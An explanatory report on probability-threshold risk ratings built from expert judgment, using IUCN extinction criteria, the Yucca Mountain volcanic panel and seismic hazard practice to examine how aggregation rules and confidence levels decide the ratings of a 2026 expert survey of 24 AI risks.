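# Probability-threshold risk ratings from expert surveys, and their use in policy for AI risks without stable base rates

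## How a probability-threshold risk rating works

A probability-threshold risk rating is a category, such as "high" or "threatened", that an assessor gives to a risk when the probability of serious harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Conservation biologists have used these ratings for three decades to classify species by extinction risk, and researchers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, whose answers put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Biologists can sometimes calculate an extinction probability from decades of population counts, but most AI risks have no such record, so the probabilities for their ratings come from expert judgment.

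A full statement of a rating has four parts:

- a harm size *x*, which an outcome must reach in order to count (one million deaths, say, or the loss of a species);
- a period *T*, within which the harm must occur;
- a probability threshold *p*;
- a confidence level *c*, which is how sure the assessor must be that the probability really is at or above *p*.

The probability that harm reaches or passes *x* within *T* is the exceedance probability. With *q* as its symbol, the rule reads:

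*q* = P(harm ≥ *x* within *T*)

Rate the risk "high" if confidence that *q* ≥ *p* is at least *c*.

An assessor calls the risk high when she is at least *c* sure that there is at least a *p* chance of harm of size *x* or worse before the period ends. The rating therefore depends on two probabilities, the chance of the harm and the assessor's confidence about that chance. Suppose an engineer is rating a dam, and the harm size is 100 deaths, the period is ten years and the threshold is 1%. She thinks it 70% likely that the chance of at least 100 deaths in that period is above 1%. The same opinion makes the dam a high risk if *c* is 50% but not if *c* is 90%. Assessors mean several things by "confidence", and some ratings have no stated *c*, in which case a best estimate above *p* is enough.

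A probability threshold means little without the period it covers. If the yearly chance of the harm stays constant at *r*, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. A 10% chance within five years therefore corresponds to about 2.1% a year, which gives 19% over ten years. Ratings that cover different periods have to be converted to the same period before they can be compared.

A rule of this form discards information. Risks with exceedance probabilities of 11% and 60% get the same label, while risks at 9% and 11% get different ones, and an outcome a hundred times worse than *x* counts no more than *x* itself. But people can agree on the probability threshold before they know which risks will cross it, and can tie an action to crossing it.

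### Criterion E of the IUCN Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List of Threatened Species, a worldwide inventory of extinction risk. It adopted numerical criteria for the list in 1994. By 2025, according to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, assessors had classified 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened. There are five criteria, A to E, and a species that meets any one of them qualifies. Criteria A to D rely on signs of danger such as falling numbers or a small range. Only criterion E is a direct statement about the probability of extinction, and IUCN (2012) gives it three thresholds:

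| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Period | Same risk as a constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | at least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 6.7% |
| Endangered | at least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% |

The last column applies the formula above to periods of 10, 20 and 100 years. Periods that depend on generation length are capped at 100 years. The harm is the same in every row, so the categories differ only in *p* and *T*. IUCN set these figures through wide consultation and concedes that "no formal justification for these values exists".

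For a species to qualify, the IUCN (2024) guidelines for assessors require a numerical analysis and do not accept verdicts like "high probability of extinction". The usual method is population viability analysis. Biologists estimate survival, reproduction and their year-to-year variation from field data, then simulate the population's future, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times, and calculate the share of runs in which the population dies out.

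Field data leave much room for error, so the guidelines suggest running an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the model. In one of IUCN's examples, a species with a generation length of ten years has an estimated extinction risk of 5–10% in 30 years, 10–30% in 50 years and 20–60% in 100 years. Over 30 years, or three generations, the whole range is below 50%, so the species is not Critically Endangered. Over 50 years, or five generations, the range includes values above and below the 20% threshold for Endangered, so that rating is uncertain. Over 100 years, even the optimistic figure is above 10%, so the species is at least Vulnerable. A very uncertain estimate can therefore support a firm rating if its whole range is on one side of the threshold.

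The choice between Vulnerable and Endangered depends on how much proof the assessor requires, represented by *c* in the general rule. In IUCN's terms, assessors with an evidentiary attitude classify a species as threatened only on strong evidence, while those with a precautionary attitude do so unless they are certain it is not threatened. IUCN tells assessors to resist the evidentiary attitude and to be "precautionary but realistic".

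Assessors have seldom used criterion E because few species have enough data for it, though how much data it needs is unsettled. Hakoyama (2026), in *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, found that when the true extinction probability is very low or very high, population records only 10–20% as long as the forecast period can be enough for a reliable estimate. The result holds under a simple model in which a population drifts up or down at a constant average rate, with random fluctuations. It therefore depends on the future working like the past, a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

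Hakoyama applied the method to two Japanese eel harvest series from 1957 to 2020. The extinction probabilities were far below every threshold in criterion E, even allowing for the confidence intervals. IUCN nonetheless classifies the eel as Endangered under criterion A because of its decline. Hakoyama regards this as a possible false alarm, since a very numerous species can lose half its population and still be far from extinction. Akçakaya and colleagues defend the general practice of using the highest category that any criterion supports, arguing that decisions often have to be made with limited information. Both positions are reasonable, but they serve different needs, and a reader who sees only the word "Endangered" cannot tell whether anyone has calculated a 20% chance of extinction.

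### Asking experts

When records are too limited for a calculation, an assessor can decline to give a rating. The Red List has a category for this, Data Deficient, but IUCN discourages its liberal use because a poorly known species may be in serious danger. The assessor can instead ask specialists, who may know how a system fails, which safeguards work and how often it has nearly failed, details that a count of past disasters leaves out. Under Red List rules, assessors may also take the plausible range for an uncertain quantity from one expert's opinion or a group's consensus.

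Expert elicitation is the use of structured procedures to obtain probabilities or quantities from specialists. The organisers define the event, choose the experts, ask for numbers and usually for reasons, and then combine the answers into one figure. The choice of method for combining them, called the aggregation rule, can determine the rating by itself. Suppose five experts put an exceedance probability at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 45%. The mean is 12% and the median is 4%. With a 10% threshold and no confidence requirement, the risk is rated high if the organisers use the mean but not if they use the median.

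The Delphi method collects expert judgments over several rounds. Experts answer separately and give their reasons. They then see their peers' anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues, who used three rounds, argue that anonymity reduces pressure to conform and the influence of senior people's status, and that repetition resolves disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. They consider the method well suited to AI, where data on many risks are limited and conditions change quickly.

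The rounds can improve an estimate by letting an expert learn from a colleague's argument, but they add no new observation of the harm. A panel whose members share a mistaken assumption can still converge on a wrong estimate. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

### Base rates and the ways they can be missing

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, since a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can distinguish high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Someone who gives every dam the average failure rate for dams may be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a sound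 dam from a cracked one.

That average is a base rate, which is the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class. If 3 of 200 comparable dams failed within ten years of inspection, the base rate is 1.5%, so the engineer from the earlier example starts above her 1% threshold before she has examined anything. If she had counted only modern dams, she might have found 1 failure in 160, or about 0.6%, and started below the threshold. A base rate is stable if the process that produced it will work the same way in the forecast period; otherwise, it describes the past accurately but predicts the future poorly.

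Some risks involve an event that has never happened. Its absence is some evidence of safety, but over a short period it is very weak evidence. If every five-year period carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, it would take 29 periods, or 145 years, before the chance of having seen no catastrophe fell below 5%. A technology that has been in wide use for five years supplies only one period, and at that level of risk there was a 90% chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. A risk can sometimes be rated even if the event has never happened. Criterion E works for some living species because biologists can count the animals and know that extinction comes when the count reaches zero. The count is a measured quantity with a known connection to the harm. Some AI risks may have no such quantity, so each has to be checked separately.

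In other cases, such as cybercrime in the United States, events are plentiful but the process behind them is changing. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists reported losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. A forecaster who used the average of the five years to 2024 as the base rate would have expected about $10 billion in 2025, less than half the reported amount. A forecaster asked whether losses would pass $20 billion in a year would have found a historical frequency of zero.

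Projecting the growth in losses instead of their level still requires an assumption about which growth rate will continue. Losses grew by an average of 41% a year from 2020 to 2024, and by 26% in 2025. If the faster rate held from 2025 onwards, annual losses would reach about $116 billion in 2030. At the slower rate, they would reach about $66 billion. Only the first projection exceeds the harm size of $100 billion a year, and the loss figures alone are not enough to choose between the two rates.

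The causes of the growth are also hard to separate. Complaints to the FBI rose by about a quarter, from 800,944 in 2022 to 1,008,597 in 2025, so most of the increase in losses came from larger losses per complaint. The totals cover only what victims choose to report, so a change in reporting habits would change them even if the amount of crime stayed the same. The ransomware figures also normally leave out lost business and repair costs. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the 2025 losses, or about 4%, though victims may often not know whether a fraudster used AI.

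A base rate can also be missing because nobody agrees on which past cases are comparable. Someone estimating the chance that an advanced AI system causes mass deaths might look to industrial accidents, earlier computer systems or the arrival of new weapons. Each class has its own frequency of disaster, and counting more carefully within one class doesn't show that it is the right one to use. A milder form of this problem exists even where data are good. Critics of the Red List have proposed measuring every species' decline over the same number of years. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that this would understate the danger to long-lived animals, which recover more slowly, and that decline should be measured over generations instead. Conservation biologists can argue such a point from population theory and can test a rule on simulated species or past extinctions, while AI forecasters have much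 less theory and evidence to draw on.

A single risk can have more than one of these problems, depending on the size of the harm. Cyberattacks that cost a company a few million dollars are common enough to count, although the count keeps changing. No cyberattack has killed a million people, and people could disagree about what would resemble one that did. Raising *x* can therefore turn a forecast about a changing process into one about something that has never happened, while the rating's label stays the same.

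People may use such a rating to rank risks, to decide which ones deserve closer study, or to trigger a legal duty once a probability passes the threshold. These uses do not all need the same accuracy. Which of them still work when no event has yet happened, when the process is changing, or when there is no agreed reference class?

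## What the confidence level refers to

The general rule for probability-threshold ratings includes a confidence level, *c*, but someone who writes "95% confident" in a risk assessment may mean any of five things:

- a sampling interval, which is a range for the panel's average that allows for the luck of which experts took part;
- an expert's own uncertainty about how often the harm would occur;
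- the share of experts whose estimates are above the threshold;
- a grade for the quality of the evidence;
- a range that an analyst has corrected in light of how experts' earlier estimates turned out.

The same panel can look confident in one of these senses and very unsure in another. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and ten experts estimate the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe within five years. Their answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%.

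### Five meanings of "95% confident"

The mean of the ten answers is 12.4%. Ten other experts would have produced a different mean, and the standard error estimates how far the mean of ten answers typically falls from the mean for the whole population of experts. It is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of experts, here 16.4/√10, or about 5.2 percentage points. For a sample of ten, the usual 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.7% to 24.1%. This interval is only approximate because the answers are few and heavily skewed.

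If the organisers repeated the survey many times, drawing experts at random from the same population, about 95% of the intervals would contain that population's average opinion. The interval is therefore a range for what experts think on average, not for the chance of catastrophe, and it doesn't account for errors that the whole population shares. It also assumes random selection, whereas most panels consist of people who agreed to take part. Saeri and colleagues report 95% sampling intervals of this kind for their AI risk figures.

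An expert's own uncertainty is a separate matter. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish two meanings of "probability". The first, which they call frequency, is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, and can be measured at least in principle. They reserve "probability" for the second, a degree of belief, and use a lottery to define its scale. Someone about to draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 has a certain degree of belief that the number will be 632 or lower. Anyone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning has the same degree of belief that the horse will win.

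A person can assign a probability to a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick needed this idea because people who saw the results of a risk analysis always asked how confident the analysts were in them. If the results already express the analysts' confidence, the question seems to be about confidence in confidence, which is hard to make sense of. If the results are frequencies, the question has a clear answer. "90% confident" then means a 90% probability that, if people took the same course of action many times, harm of a given size would occur no more often than a stated frequency.

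This is the meaning that fits *c* most closely, and it can give odd results. Imagine an expert who thinks it 80% likely that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and 20% likely that it is 50%. Her overall probability of catastrophe is the weighted average:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%

An expert's overall probability can be above the 10% threshold even when she is 80% sure that the true frequency is below it. The risk is then high under a rule that uses her overall probability, but not under one that requires her to be at least 50% sure that the true frequency is above the threshold.

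Her statement also depends on a thought experiment in which the same situation recurs many times. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the unplanned shutdown of a turbine at a particular power plant. An engineer can imagine running that plant for millions of years and combine general knowledge of turbines with records from this plant and similar ones. For five years of AI development, the expert would have to decide what stays the same in each repetition, such as the companies, the laws or the pace of research. Two experts who choose differently are uncertain about different frequencies. Saeri and colleagues had each expert distribute 100 points across five levels of harm instead of asking for such a range. This gave a single probability for the catastrophic level, which doesn't show how sure the expert was that the chance exceeded 10%.

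The share of experts above the threshold is easier to calculate. In the example, three of the ten answers are above 10% and one is exactly 10%, so the share is 30% or 40% depending on whether the rule requires "more than" or "at least" 10%. The share helps show whether a high average reflects a common view or a minority's. A 30% share would mean a 30% probability that the risk exceeds the threshold only if exactly one expert were right and each were equally likely to be that one. Experts also read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so nine who agree may all be relying on the same argument.

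In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before the group discusses them.

Mastrandrea and colleagues put confidence and likelihood on separate scales in their guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Likelihood expresses probability in words. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. Confidence has five grades, from "very low" to "very high", and IPCC authors choose one by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement about it (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability,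 and that it differs from statistical confidence.

The two scales distinguish cases that would look the same if only a probability were given. An engineer may get a 10% failure rate from the records of several hundred dams, while a panel may arrive at 10% by guessing about a machine nobody has built. The probabilities are equal, but the engineer's is far less likely to change next year. Under the IPCC guidance, authors should give the probability of an event only when confidence is high or very high. If the ten experts in the example had little evidence to go on, the authors would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave out the 12.4%. They also could not write "about as likely as not", because the guidance forbids using that phrase to express a lack of knowledge.

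Such a grade cannot serve as *c* because no formula converts "high confidence" into 95%. Grades are also hard to assign consistently. In the climate assessment that followed, author teams combined the two scales in different ways and often did not explain how.

The remaining meaning requires a record of past estimates. Suppose experts have given 90% ranges for many quantities that researchers later measured, and only half of those ranges contained the true value. An analyst could widen the experts' next ranges by the amount that would have made the earlier ones contain 90% of the true values. She could also give more weight to the experts who did best, as the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed. Unlike in the other four meanings, "90%" would then refer to how often experts have been right, but only if the new question resembles the old ones. Saeri and colleagues chose their panel for its knowledge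 of AI risks and describe its members as specialists without a forecasting record, so an analyst has no past scores to use in correcting their answers.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Seven plausible rules, applied to the ten answers, divide almost evenly:

| Rule for rating the risk "high" | Result | High? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean is above 10% | 12.4% | Yes |
| Median is above 10% | 4% | No |
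| Geometric mean is above 10% | 5.3% | No |
| Most experts are above 10% | 3 of 10 | No |
| At least a quarter of experts are above 10% | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| All of the 95% interval for the mean is above 10% | 0.7–24.1% | No |
| Some of the 95% interval for the mean is above 10% | 0.7–24.1% | Yes |

The last two rules correspond to the evidentiary and precautionary attitudes that the IUCN describes for endangered species. They use the same interval and differ only in who bears the burden of proof.

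The argument for the mean comes from probability theory. If a reader has no reason to trust one expert over another, and gives each a one-in-ten chance of being right, her own probability of catastrophe must be 12.4%. Kaplan and Garrick derive the same result for one person's uncertainty about a coin, where the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by how likely it is. Similarly, an insurer covering a $100 billion loss would need $12.4 billion in premiums to break even on average. If it used the median instead, it would collect $4 billion and could expect to lose heavily.

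But the mean can depend on one person. The expert who answered 50% contributes 5 of the 12.4 percentage points, and the mean of the other nine answers is 8.2%, below the threshold. She may have a strong argument that the others missed, or she may have answered 50% because she had no idea, and the mean is the same in either case.

The median is steadier. It would still be 4% if she had answered 90%, and it is easy to interpret because half the panel is on either side of it. But it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If six experts answered 1% and four answered 90%, the median would be 1% and the mean 36.6%, and few officials would want to be told only the median.

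The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together. It treats a change from 1% to 2% like a change from 10% to 20%, which suits experts whose answers differ by multiples rather than by a few percentage points. High answers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean, but very low answers affect it much more, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. If one of the experts who answered 1% had answered 0.001%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 5.3% to 2.7%, while the ordinary mean would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points.

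The case for the mean is stronger for a one-off decision in which the expected loss matters. The individual answers are still worth publishing beside it, because when the mean depends on one expert's answer, her reasons need checking.

### Volcanic risk at Yucca Mountain

In 1996 a panel of ten specialists in volcanism estimated the chance that a dike, a sheet of rising magma, would cut through a repository for high-level radioactive waste that the US Department of Energy had proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Small volcanoes had erupted near the site in the geologically recent past. The safety assessment could leave out any event less likely than the regulatory cut-off of one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is about one in 100 million a year.

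The department's contractor described the method and results in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996). Each expert's model was a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one assumption is defensible. The experts assigned weights to the options for how far back to count eruptions, how to divide the region into zones and how long a dike might be. Each path through the tree leads to a yearly frequency, and multiplying the weights along the path gives the probability that this frequency is correct. The result for each expert is a probability distribution over a frequency, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The contractor then averaged the ten distributions, giving every expert equal weight.

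The panel's mean estimate of the frequency was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, one and a half times the cut-off of 10⁻⁸. The 5th percentile was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a twentieth of the cut-off, and the 95th was 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, nearly five times the cut-off. A regulator who compares the mean with the cut-off has to keep volcanoes in the assessment. So does one who requires 95% confidence that the frequency is below the cut-off before leaving them out. But a regulator who requires 95% confidence that the frequency is above the cut-off before including them can leave them out.

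Six of the ten experts had means above the cut-off, and a seventh was just below it, at 9.9 × 10⁻⁹. The ten means ranged from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Their median is 1.25 times the cut-off and their geometric mean is 1.07 times the cut-off. Unlike in the invented example, the choice between averages does not change the result, although it comes close. Wendell Duffield gave the lowest estimate. He relied strongly on the most recent eruptions and largely confined future ones to the nearby Crater Flat area, in effect choosing a narrower reference class than his colleagues did.

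Differences between the experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest was each expert's own stated uncertainty, and the largest part of that came from estimating an eruption rate from very few eruptions. To test how much the choice of experts mattered, the contractor recalculated the results for every possible smaller panel, including all 252 panels of five. It then used bootstrapping to create 1,000 panels of ten by drawing at random from the original experts, with repeats allowed. The results were stable, and the contractor concluded that repeating the whole study would be unlikely to produce a significantly different answer.

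That conclusion holds for a new panel with the same evidence. When a later update used new data, including evidence on buried volcanoes, the 95th percentile roughly doubled to 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, while the 5th hardly moved. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. Resampling the original panel could not have predicted that new evidence would widen the range.

### The mean or a percentile in earthquake analysis

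Engineers who design for earthquakes need to know how often shaking of a given strength will occur at a site. The analysts who estimate this also use logic trees, but they disagree about how to summarize the spread of results. Some take the mean of all the branches as the hazard, while others use percentiles, often the median.

In the 1990s the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee wrote guidelines that asked analysts to separate aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in the earthquakes themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, the analyst's lack of knowledge. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Research Council panel that reviewed the guidelines (1997) objected that the boundary between the two depends on the analyst's model. For a site in the eastern United States, one analyst might treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over an area, while another might model a set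 of hidden faults whose number and positions are unknown. Since little is known about the faults, both get about the same mean. But the second treats as ignorance much of what the first treats as randomness, so all her percentiles are different, including the median, which the committee had noted people sometimes prefer because it is stable.

Suppose the expert who was 80% sure of 2% and 20% sure of 50% is unsure because the answer depends on a fact she doesn't know, such as whether a safeguard works. If that fact stays the same in every imagined repetition, she is 20% confident that the frequency exceeds 10%. If it varies between repetitions, the frequency is 11.6% and she is certain that it exceeds 10%. Her beliefs about the coming five years are identical in both cases, but a rule that demands 95% confidence would rate the risk differently solely because of how she set up the model.

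In the panel's example, a sensible person would accept the same bets on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is all randomness, and after it has landed under someone's hand, when the uncertainty is all ignorance. The panel therefore favoured the mean, except where new evidence may change it during a project's life. If the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit after a building is finished, the owner may have to pay for costly strengthening, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain. The panel suggested showing decision-makers each expert's mean as a rough guide to how far the estimate might move. AI risks fall under this exception because the evidence about them changes from month to month.

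Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), defend the full distribution with a coin example. Tim has two bent coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, with rates of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If she picks again before every toss, the long-run share of heads will also be 54%. But if she keeps tossing the coin she picked first, the share will be 30, 40, 70 or 80%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that earthquake hazard resembles tossing the same coin repeatedly, because a site has one true hazard, which the mean of the branches will almost never match. They warn that testing a model by its mean alone can lead analysts to reject a reliable one.

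Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. For a bet on one toss, 54% is the right figure even if the coin never changes. Multiplying 54% by itself ten times gives about a 0.2% chance of ten heads in a row, but if the same unknown coin is used throughout, the true chance is about 2.7%, because she may have picked one of Tom's. The mean is therefore enough for a single rating over a single period, but anyone combining several periods, or several risks that depend on the same unknown fact, also needs the spread.

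Even an analyst who wants only the mean has to consider the spread. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that failing to capture the uncertainty in the inputs can bias the mean. For instance, if the expert had overlooked her pessimistic case, she would have answered 2% instead of 11.6%.

### Larger panels

Recruiting more experts narrows a sampling interval, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the panel's size. Suppose the organisers of the ten-person survey recruit 1,000 experts, and 100 of them give each of the original ten answers. The mean is still 12.4%, but its 95% interval is now about 11.4% to 13.4%. The whole interval is now above the threshold, so the risk passes a test that it failed with ten experts. The median is still 4%, and 70% of the experts put the chance at 10% or less. The 1,000 experts disagree as much as the original ten did, and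 they have no more evidence about the technology.

A sampling interval can therefore be narrow because the panel is large or its members agree, even if the risk is poorly understood. At Yucca Mountain, about two-thirds of the variance came from the individual experts' own uncertainty, which a hundred more volcanologists studying the same few eruptions would not have removed. In the AI survey, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8%, with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes the 10% threshold. Four times as many experts giving similar answers would have narrowed the interval to roughly 11–15%, entirely above the threshold, even if no one had learned anything new about false information.

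## The 2026 survey that rated 24 AI risks

The false-information estimate comes from a survey that MIT FutureTech ran with the University of Queensland in late 2025 and published in June 2026. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare AI risks with one another, so they asked about 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The categories range from toxic content to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users.

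Five researchers designed the survey and analysed the answers. Many of the paper's other 183 authors sat on the panel. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Two of its employees joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian trade report.

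### The panel and the questions

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts by emailing people from their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks and posting a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Twelve reported working for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

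Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied, from 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems to 34 for environmental harm. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

The three Delphi rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, some of the comments from other experts came with AI-generated summaries. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so leaving a rating unchanged took no effort. An expert who left a rating unchanged may have considered and rejected the other experts' arguments, or may not have read them.

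In the main question, whose wording MIT FutureTech has published, experts rated "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years for each risk. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels. Catastrophic is the highest level, so the share of points an expert gave it is her exceedance probability for a catastrophe. The published figure for each risk is the mean of these probabilities. A risk belongs to the group of 18 if its mean is at least 10%, with no requirement about confidence.

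The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their current practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The researchers kept this description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

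### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
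| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would a total surveillance state. The published probabilities cover all these outcomes together, so readers can't work out how likely the panel thought a million deaths were. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the columns may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

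The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey considered that too low, and some AI-related risks, including cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but did not extend the severe level, so a $50 billion loss falls between the two levels.

The definitions also don't specify whether to add up losses over the five years. At the 2025 rate, the internet crime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years without any single disaster, although only about 4% of them came from complaints that mentioned AI. At least one panel member seems to have added up yearly losses, writing that it would be hard for pragmatic measures to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion over five years. Another asked whether to count all the harm an AI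 system causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. This expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, those patients might have missed out anyway. Experts who agreed on the facts could therefore have given different answers.

### Results

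The count of 18 risks applies to business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

Saeri and colleagues report 95% intervals for the five risks they rank as most severe. The last column below applies a stricter rule that the whole interval must be above 10%. The mitigated figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site.

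| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation | Passes the stricter rule under business as usual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | Yes |
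| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% | No |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or designing weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause such harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

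These five risks have the highest severity scores, but they are not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates the score by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighting each level by its probability. A risk with no chance of catastrophe can therefore score the same as one with a 50% chance. A risk that is equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, and one that is equally likely to cause minor harm or a catastrophe scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. False information makes the top five, although misalignment and environmental harm both have a higher chance of catastrophe, at about 17%. The five scores run from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means little.

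With mitigation, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, while the estimate for environmental harm fell by only five, from 17% to 12%. Experts may have thought competition easier to restrain, but the survey had no question about which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues add that higher estimates have more room to fall, and that their design cannot separate these explanations.

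The researchers also asked all the experts, regardless of specialism, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this list but 20th by severity, perhaps because experts cared about harms that the scale did not capture well.

The researchers consider one of the 24 ratings, for the welfare of AI systems, to have little value. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so experts had to adapt the column on human rights, and several wrote that their answers reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and caution against reading its low rating as a judgment that it is unimportant.

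### How many of the 18 pass the stricter rule

The five printed intervals show that at least four of the 18 risks pass the stricter rule and at least one fails. The paper plots the other intervals in a supplementary chart. A rough calculation from the printed figures suggests which kinds of risk are likely to fail.

The five intervals and the numbers of raters imply a standard deviation of 20 to 29 percentage points for each risk. If answers for the other risks varied as much, a risk with 100 raters would need a mean of roughly 14% to 16% to pass. A risk with a mean only slightly above 10% would fail unless its raters agreed unusually closely.

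Misalignment had 125 raters and a mean of about 17%, so it would probably pass. Environmental harm had about the same mean but only 34 raters, so its interval would probably extend below 10%. Governance failure had 155 raters and a mean of 14%, which is too close to the cutoff to tell whether it would pass.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for the mitigation scenario. With 120 raters and a mean of 12%, dangerous capabilities would pass only if the standard deviation were about 11 points or less, and it was about 26 under business as usual. The other four risks that stay above 10% have the same or a lower mean and fewer raters, so probably none of the five would pass.

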